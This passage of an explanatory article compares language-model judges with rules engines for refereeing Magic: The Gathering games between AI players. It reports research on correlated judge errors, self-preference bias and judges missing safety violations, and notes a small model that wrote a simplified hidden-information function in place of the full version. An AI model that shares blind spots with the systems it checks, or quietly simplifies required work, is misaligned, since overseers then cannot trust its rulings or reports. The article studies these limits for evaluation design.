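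The judges' errors on the first set had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. In a simple model, the three judges all give the same ruling 56% of the time and rule independently otherwise. If each judge missed 10% of errors, a majority vote would miss 6.8%. Adding the second and third judges would therefore remove about a third of the misses, compared with nearly three-quarters if the judges' errors were unrelated.

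Researchers often convert such a correlation, *ρ*, into an *effective number of judges*:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For these three models, the result is 1.4 effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found about 2.2 for nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged how the sentences in 1,000 pairs were logically related, and their answers were scored against the majority opinion of 100 people. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best single model scored 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

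People also disagreed about many of those sentences, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings. But Kohli found almost the same effective number, 2.0, on a second test with fixed answers, where the panel scored 92.7% and the best single judge 95.5%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped.

Some shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which count against every model that answers correctly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed six of 46 difficult science questions, and listed flawed questions as one possible reason. This matters most for very accurate judges, because a few bad labels can make up a large part of their errors.

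How often two models make the same mistake also depends on which models they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on a hard science test. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 47% of the time in one pair and 2% in another. A tester could therefore look for judges that rarely fail together, but would need a set of plays with known rulings to find them.

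A model's maker is a poor guide to which other models share its errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. Small open models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones, but adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90% to 91.5%. That was still below the 93.3% reached by the three strongest models, because weaker judges also add errors of their own.

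### Do judges favour their own mistakes?

When the player and the judge are the same model, their errors are likely to overlap even more. Lu and colleagues measured a judge's benefit as the difference in accuracy between the answers it accepted and all the answers. For example, if a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 80% of the accepted answers are right, the benefit is 20 percentage points. The benefit was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from a different model family. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose answers more closely resembled their own.

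The stronger families in that study gained almost nothing from checking their own work. One reason may be that they had already checked it while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families.

The effect extends to models that are similar but not identical. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested nine judges on 39 models, and every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because a judge that gives the same wrong answer marks it as right. The judges also underrated stronger models because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

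It is less clear whether judges recognise and favour their own work. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too highly, while older Claude models showed almost no such bias and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most of the self-preference reported in earlier studies comes from uncertainty. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than another model's, and measured how often the judge still preferred its own. When they replaced that answer with a similarly poor one from a third model, the judge often preferred that one too. On one general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5 72B favoured its own wrong answers 62% of the time, only 19 percentage points more often than it favoured other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448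 comparisons, controlling for the judge's preference for a third model's poor answers removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference.

That finding weakens the claim that the judge favours its own work, but not the case against using the same model as player and judge. If both share a misreading, the illegal action stays in the game even when the judge is unbiased.

### Ways to lower the error rate

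Several changes can make a judge model more reliable, though the measurements come from outside Magic.

A stronger judge helps, as the range of scores in *Hard2Verify* shows. More reasoning before each ruling also helps. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its combined score for approving correct steps and catching wrong ones rose from 61 to 75. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that longer reasoning also reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues got less consistent results with step-by-step reasoning, and some Qwen models became more biased.

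Asking the same judge several times barely improves its rulings. Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over as many as 16 quick rulings from gpt-oss-20B and found no meaningful improvement over a single ruling. Mohammadi tried three votes per run, which tripled the cost for no measurable gain. The voting judge missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases it raised no objection in any of its three votes.

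A harness can also split the judging into narrower questions. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) compared a general judge with five specialised ones, each checking one aspect of a proof. The specialised judges agreed well with human markers, while the general judge agreed poorly. The test used only 80 proofs from the development set, so the judges may do worse on new ones. A Magic version could have separate judges for mana, timing, targets and the movement of cards, but nobody seems to have tested one.

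Another option is to have the judge work out the answer before it reads the player's. According to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), this makes a judge much better at spotting wrong answers, provided its own answer is right. If its own answer is wrong, it may reject a correct answer from the player. In Magic, the method would help a judge that tracks the board well, but it could mislead a judge that tracks it poorly.

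The evidence for quoting the rules to the judge is weaker, because none of these studies compared the same judge with and without the rules. Having the rules was also not enough in *Claw-Eval* (2026). Gemini 3 Flash received the full transcript of each agent's work and the source code of the program that defined the violations, but it still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program's exact checks had found. When it also received complete system logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

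Human review of objections would correct most of the wrong ones. In the 200-action game, a reviewer would examine about 17 plays instead of 200, and a perfect reviewer would overturn the 9.6 wrong objections. But the reviewer would never see the illegal actions the judge had approved, so the chance of a game with no such actions would still be 43%. In *PROBE*, which had a judge that objected too often, reviewers would have had to examine 159 objections to confirm 38, and the four violations the judge missed would have remained. The study compared the judge with people but didn't test such a review process.

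Review would work better with a panel in which any one judge can object. Three independent judges with the original error rates would miss 0.1% of illegal actions, but they would raise about 27 wrong objections per game, which the reviewer would have to overturn. The benefit would again be smaller if the judges made the same errors. When Mohammadi counted a run as faulty if any of the three votes was an objection, the judge caught 36% of the invented promises instead of 16%, and it wrongly rejected 2% of correct runs instead of 1%.

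Of the ways to make a judge model more reliable, giving it a trusted record of the right answer has the best-measured benefit. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gave a judge model the correct answers to factual questions, and its marks matched a human's at least 98% of the time in small samples. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites a benchmark on which judges lost 5 to 18 percentage points of accuracy without the reference answer. For a judge of Magic, the closest equivalent is an accurate record of the board before and after every action. Neither the player nor the judge can reliably write that record, so the harness would need software that moves the cards correctly, which is part of what a rules engine does.

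## Can rules written as code do what a judge model cannot?

A rules engine keeps the accurate record of the board that a judge model needs. It runs the same code every time someone casts Walk with the Ancestors, so if it puts the exiled cards back correctly in one game, it will do so in the next. The players never write down the new board, so nobody has to check their version.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of ways to simulate an agent's surroundings, adds that people can inspect and replay such a program. A judge model may give two different rulings on the same play, and reading its instructions won't show which to expect.

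But an engine can be consistently wrong. In MTG Arena, the card Ninja's Kunai should deal 3 damage once, after its player sacrifices it (puts it into the graveyard). The Wizards developer WotC_BenFinkel explained that a faulty version of the code treated every permanent the player had sacrificed as the Kunai, so each one dealt damage. The company runs more than 3,000 automated tests every night, but they had not caught the mistake.

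### A language model writes the engine

Writing an engine by hand takes a long time, so researchers have asked language models to do it. The result is a *code world model*, a program that a language model writes from a game's rules and that acts as a rules engine for that game. At Google DeepMind, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, built an agent around this idea. It works in five steps:

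1. The agent plays a few games with random moves (five in the experiments), while a correct engine records every state, legal action and score.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the written rules and these records, then writes a Python program that lists legal actions, updates the state, works out what each player can see and calculates the score.
3. Test software turns each recorded move into checks. One check might give the program a recorded state and action and compare its next state with the real one.
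4. When a check fails, Gemini gets the error message and writes a new version. The software keeps several versions and usually repairs one that already passes many checks or has had few repairs. It stops when a version passes everything or after 500 calls to the model.
5. During a game, a search program uses the finished code to run 1,000 simulations before each move, then picks the move that did best.

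Gemini therefore makes no decisions once the game starts. Games with hidden information need one more function, because the search has to start from a complete position and the player can't see all of it. Gemini writes this function, which generates a guess at the hidden events, and the software checks that the guess would have produced exactly what the player saw.

The researchers invented four of the ten games, so those four could not have been in Gemini's training data. The five games with hidden information were harder than the other five, which included backgammon, Connect Four and a new form of chess, and in which the programs passed at least 99.9% of checks on 10,000 fresh moves.

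| Game | Checks of the rules passed | Checks of the hidden state passed | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of War (new) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |

The 500 calls allowed for gin rummy did not produce a correct program. Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to the game's multi-stage scoring. After a player knocks, the opponent may add cards to the knocker's sets and runs, both players count their deadwood, and the knocker takes a penalty if the opponent's total is equal or lower. Five sample games include few of the possible outcomes.

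### Nine games out of ten

Lehrach and colleagues' agent then played each of the ten games 100 times in each seat against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves. The agent did at least as well as Gemini in nine of them. But the software didn't tell the players which moves were legal, and a single illegal move lost the game. Gemini forfeited all 200 games of backgammon and 189 of 200 in the new form of chess. These forfeits may reflect trouble with the notation as well as the rules. Connect Four is better evidence of stronger play, because the agent won all 200 games and only three by forfeit.

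The exception was Hand of War, where the agent won about a third of its games and lost 59%. Problems in its own code were part of the cause, since 50 of its 118 losses were forfeits. In Leduc poker, it broke even in one seat and came out ahead in the other, though its results varied a lot.

Gin rummy is one of the nine, which is surprising because its program failed a quarter of its checks. Gemini forfeited 99% of its games in one seat and all of them in the other. Against the same kind of search program running on the correct rules, the agent forfeited 94% of its games.

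Forfeits account for all the gin rummy scores in the study. When the agent played Gemini from the first seat, it forfeited 1% of games, Gemini forfeited 99%, and the agent averaged 120.54 points. If a forfeit counts for 123 points, the expected average is (0.99 − 0.01) × 123, which is exactly 120.54. The same calculation reproduces every other gin rummy score, so the games that reached a proper end added nothing to either side's total. The agent lost points on average even against a player that moved at random, and all of that loss came from forfeits.

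In a stricter version of the experiment, the sample games left out the hidden cards, and the agent forfeited at least 97% of its gin rummy games against the random player. These results date from October 2025 and depend on Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability to write code. Nobody seems to have published the same test with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which might do far better.

An engine that only referees a game has an easier job. It deals the cards itself, so it never needs to infer a hidden hand. For such an engine, the 74.6% in the table would matter but the 53.8% wouldn't.

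### Code that only checks moves

If a correct engine is already running the game, a filter is enough to stop a player from making illegal moves. In Kaggle's Game Arena chess contest, illegal moves accounted for 78% of losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Flash write code to prevent illegal moves.

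The code has one function that proposes a move and another that checks whether a move is legal. In each round of training, the code plays ten games at once, for up to 1,000 steps, and stops at the first illegal move or crash. The software passes at most five failures to a component that sorts the errors, and Flash then rewrites the code. Flash revises both functions if the checking function approved an illegal move, but only the proposing function if the check correctly rejected it. As in the DeepMind team's earlier study, the software keeps several versions of the code and chooses which one to improve.

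Lou and colleagues used 145 one-player and two-player text games, including blackjack, the Italian card game Briscola and several kinds of poker. Many are versions of the same game, such as nine of the number puzzle 2048, so there are fewer than 145 distinct games. Where a game's text listed the available moves, the researchers removed the list. In a final test of ten runs per game, each up to 1,000 steps long, the code made no illegal moves. Training took an average of 14.5 rounds across the 32 games the researchers examined most closely, but chess took 64 and the card game German Whist took 43.

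During play, Flash chooses a move, the code checks it, and Flash tries again if the code rejects it. With this filter, Flash won 56% and lost 38% of 16 two-player games against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pro had no filter, so some of Flash's advantage may have come from Pro's illegal moves. Giving both models the same filter would show how much.

In another version, the code chose every move without the model. This version averaged 0.870 out of 1 on 16 single-player games, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. Running the code cost almost nothing, while the tests of GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

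The perfect record counts only illegal moves that got through, not legal moves that the code wrongly refused, so a filter that allowed only a few safe moves would also score 100%. This limits comparisons with a judge model, because Lou and colleagues measured the code's miss rate but not its false-objection rate.

Both methods also start with a correct engine. Lehrach and colleagues used one to record the sample games, and Lou and colleagues used one to tell Flash which moves were illegal. For a game that nobody has coded yet, a tester would have to get that information from people or from records of real games.

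### Rules that random games rarely reach

Code that passes every test can still be wrong about something the tests never reached. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how such an error can decide games. Its example is a chess-like game on a five-by-five board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals survive for 100 moves.

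Random players usually blunder into a capture long before the tiebreak applies. It decided 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%), but about half of the games between competent search programs. An engine without the tiebreak rule scores those games as draws, so a player who relies on that engine sees no reason to protect a lead in pieces.

Suppose a rule decides a share *r* of random games and the tester checks the engine against *N* of them. If the games are independent, then

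chance that no test game shows the rule = (1 − *r*)^*N*

With *r* at 2.5% and 40 test games, the chance is 36%. The table applies the same formula to other rates, which Aguilar Martín obtained by raising or lowering the 100-move limit.

| Random games the rule decides | Chance that 40 test games miss it | Chance that 200 test games miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 1% | almost none |
| 5.6% | 10% | almost none |
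| 2.5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1.1% | 63% | 10% |
| 0.7% | 77% | 26% |

Aguilar Martín measured the effect of omitting the tiebreak by hand-writing two engines, identical except for that rule, and having the same search program play with each. Against an equal opponent, the program scored 49.5% with the correct engine and 40.4% with the other, a loss of about nine percentage points. A tester who relies on 40 random games has a 36% chance of missing the rule, so the expected loss is about three points.

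The language model GPT-5.4 mini then wrote 20 engines from a description that left out the tiebreak. Nine passed every test, and for all nine, no sample game had ended by the tiebreak. These engines scored only 34.5%, perhaps because they contained other small mistakes. When the description included the tiebreak, all 20 engines passed and scored 47.1%.

So the model could easily code the rule once it had read it, but working the rule out from examples was harder. Aguilar Martín gave two sizes of GPT-5.4 a set of 54 real moves that demonstrated the tiebreak, along with 12 rounds of repair. The resulting programs passed 95.9% of the tests but still lacked the rule. Each of these repairs ran only once per model, but several other attempts ended the same way.

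For Magic, the missing description is a smaller concern than the weakness of random testing, because the official rules and card texts are public and a model writing an engine can read them. Random tests can still miss a rule that the model read but coded wrongly. About 32,000 cards form roughly 512 million pairs, and most of those pairs will never appear together in a set of random games.

Games between good players make better tests than random games. In a second, artificial game, 2,000 random games did not reveal an error, but Aguilar Martín found it by replacing just one of them with a game played by a strong program. However, that program needed its own correct engine. Someone testing code for Magic could instead use records of human games, if they contain enough detail to check each move.

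### Smaller models as engine writers

Repairing code hundreds of times with a leading model is expensive, so in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write an engine in a single attempt. They trained it on 23 games, first with correct programs to copy and then with rewards for code that passed automatic checks. They tested it on seven other games.

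| Model | Overall score | Code structure | Runs without faults | Follows the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 47.3% | 77.5% | 70.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 53.2% | 86.3% | 75.1% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 98.4% | 84.6% | 33.8% |

The overall score overstates how well these engines implement the game's rules. After training, the small model's programs passed most checks of their structure and stability, but only about one in seven of the checks on the rules. In gin rummy, neither the trained model nor GPT-4o passed any of the rule checks. The trained model sometimes wrote a simplified function for hidden information, with a comment in the code that the full version was too difficult.

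GPT-4o is an old model and had only one attempt per program, so its score doesn't show what current models can do. The rule checks are also imperfect, because a language model wrote the example games they are based on and may have made mistakes.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more resource-intensive method. A model translates each game's rules into C++ code and gets up to 100 attempts to fix the errors that the compiler reports. The compiler can catch a missing bracket or a variable of the wrong type, but not a mistake in the game's rules, such as letting a player knock with 11 points of deadwood.

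### Why Magic is hard to code

Rigaux and Kashima note in *Predicting Drafted Deck Strength for "Magic"* (2026) that chess has a short, fixed set of rules, whereas Magic keeps gaining cards that can change its rules. An engine that handled every combination of cards separately would soon be impossible to maintain.

MTG Arena avoids this by keeping the cards out of the main program. Werner, one of its engineers, describes the design in *On Whiteboards, Naps, and Living Breakthrough*. The main program contains only the basic rules, such as the order of a turn and the steps of casting a spell. It uses those rules to draft a list of a player's legal actions, and small pieces of code for individual cards then add and remove entries. For example, Yawgmoth's Will adds cards from the graveyard, while Meddling Mage removes any card with a particular name. Together they give the right list, though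 neither piece of code refers to the other.

A second program translates the English text of each card into this code. About 80% of new cards work without further effort, and engineers have to extend the program for the rest. Living Breakthrough was one of those. When its controller casts a spell, opponents can't cast spells of the same mana value until that player's next turn. Werner's first version seemed to work, and then the problems began:

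- The code blocked some spells with X in their cost completely, when it should have blocked only certain values of X.
- The engine had no way to ask a player for X while ruling out particular values, so another team had to change the part of the game that players see.
- A creature called Endless One, cast with X at 5, has a mana value of 5 on the stack and 0 on the battlefield. The code looked the number up again after the creature arrived and lifted the restriction too early.
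- Testers then found a further fault with X spells that a player casts for free.

Werner found the Endless One fault by luck, because the card was in a test script. The work also covered future cards with similar wording, so each card took less effort than it seems. But MTG Arena regenerates the code for every card with each release, according to a developer's account in *Why I decided not to do Emrakul and how we shipped it*. A change to the translation program can therefore affect old cards as well as new ones.

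XMage, the engine behind mage-bench, now supports more than 32,000 different cards according to its README, up from 25,000 on an older page of the XMage wiki. Newer projects cover much less. mage-go (2026) supports two players and mostly early cards, and leaves out later mechanics such as planeswalkers and sagas. phase-rs still lacks thousands of cards and invites volunteers to have a language model write the code for the missing cards.

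Speed is a difficulty for rules engines, as well as coverage. *Exponential Behavior in Magic* (Neuwirth, 2026) describes Arcana, an engine built for training programs to play Magic. Neuwirth found faults in all the existing options. MTG Arena lacks most of the game's older cards and slows down when the stack is full, and Forge, an independent engine, was too slow for the experiments Neuwirth wanted to run. A game in Arcana later made a supercomputer job time out.

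The essay explains how this happens using the creature Scute Swarm. Once its controller has enough lands, each new land doubles the number of Scute Swarms, so one becomes 1,024 after ten lands. If another card gives the player life whenever a creature arrives, the tenth land alone triggers 512 effects. With a card that doubles the number of new creatures, the total triples with each land and reaches 59,049 after ten. The engine must check after each effect whether anything else should happen, so its work grows as fast as the number of creatures.

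Players at a table can track a thousand identical creatures by writing "1,024" on a piece of paper. An engine needs special code to treat them as a group and to detect when one of them stops being identical. Speed matters most for search programs and for training, which need huge numbers of games. *UrzaGPT* (2025), a study of card selection, compared the model's choices with people's instead of testing its decks in play, because it had no fast simulator of the full game. A test of a few hundred games between language models can use a slower engine, since the models take much longer to answer than the engine takes to update the board.

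### Code and judge compared

| | Rules engine | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only cards that someone has coded | Any card whose text it receives |
| Cost | Mostly before the first game | A model call for every ruling |
| New cards | Need testing, and often new code | Need only their text |
| The board | One stored copy | Whatever the harness or the player supplies |
| Typical failures | The same wrong result each time, a crash or a time-out | Missed illegal actions and wrong objections, which can vary between rulings |
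| Repair | One correction fixes every later game | A new prompt or model may help, but the error can return |

The judge model's advantage is greatest on the day a new set comes out, because an engine can't play a card until its code supports that card. This matters a lot for a service meant to offer every card. It matters less for a test of language models, because the tester chooses the decks and a few dozen well-tested cards are enough for many games.

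Code costs less than a judge model as the number of games grows. The failed gin rummy engine took 500 model calls. A judge that rules on 200 actions per game would make that many calls in two and a half games, and would need more for every further game. Simple engines are very cheap to build, and Aguilar Martín spent about $2 on model calls for the whole study. Magic engines such as XMage and MTG Arena took years of work, but XMage is free to use.

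How a rules engine and a judge model fail may matter more than how often they fail. If 1% of an engine's cards are faulty and a game uses 30 different cards, about 26% of games will include a faulty card (1 − 0.99^30). However, each fault appears whenever the same situation comes up, so a tester can reproduce it, correct it and replay the affected games. A judge model that misses an illegal action may catch an identical one later, so a tester who finds one mistake learns little about where to look for others.

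A simpler program could do some of the bookkeeping without any card rules. It would store the zones and move cards between them when a player asks, so no card could be in two places at once. MTG Bench's tools do roughly this for the deck, and GPT-5.5 still left the exiled cards where they were, because the program had no rule for returning them. Bookkeeping software can also prevent wrong totals, but catching an effect that a player forgot requires code for the card's rules.

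A tester who wants a few unsupported cards could use an engine for everything it covers and a judge model for the rest. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5% of legal actions. If the engine handled 190 of the 200 actions in a game, the judge would make about one such mistake every two games, instead of almost ten per game if it ruled on every action. The judge would also receive the board state from the engine instead of relying on a player's description. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because unsupported cards are often complicated and the remaining rulings might be harder than average.
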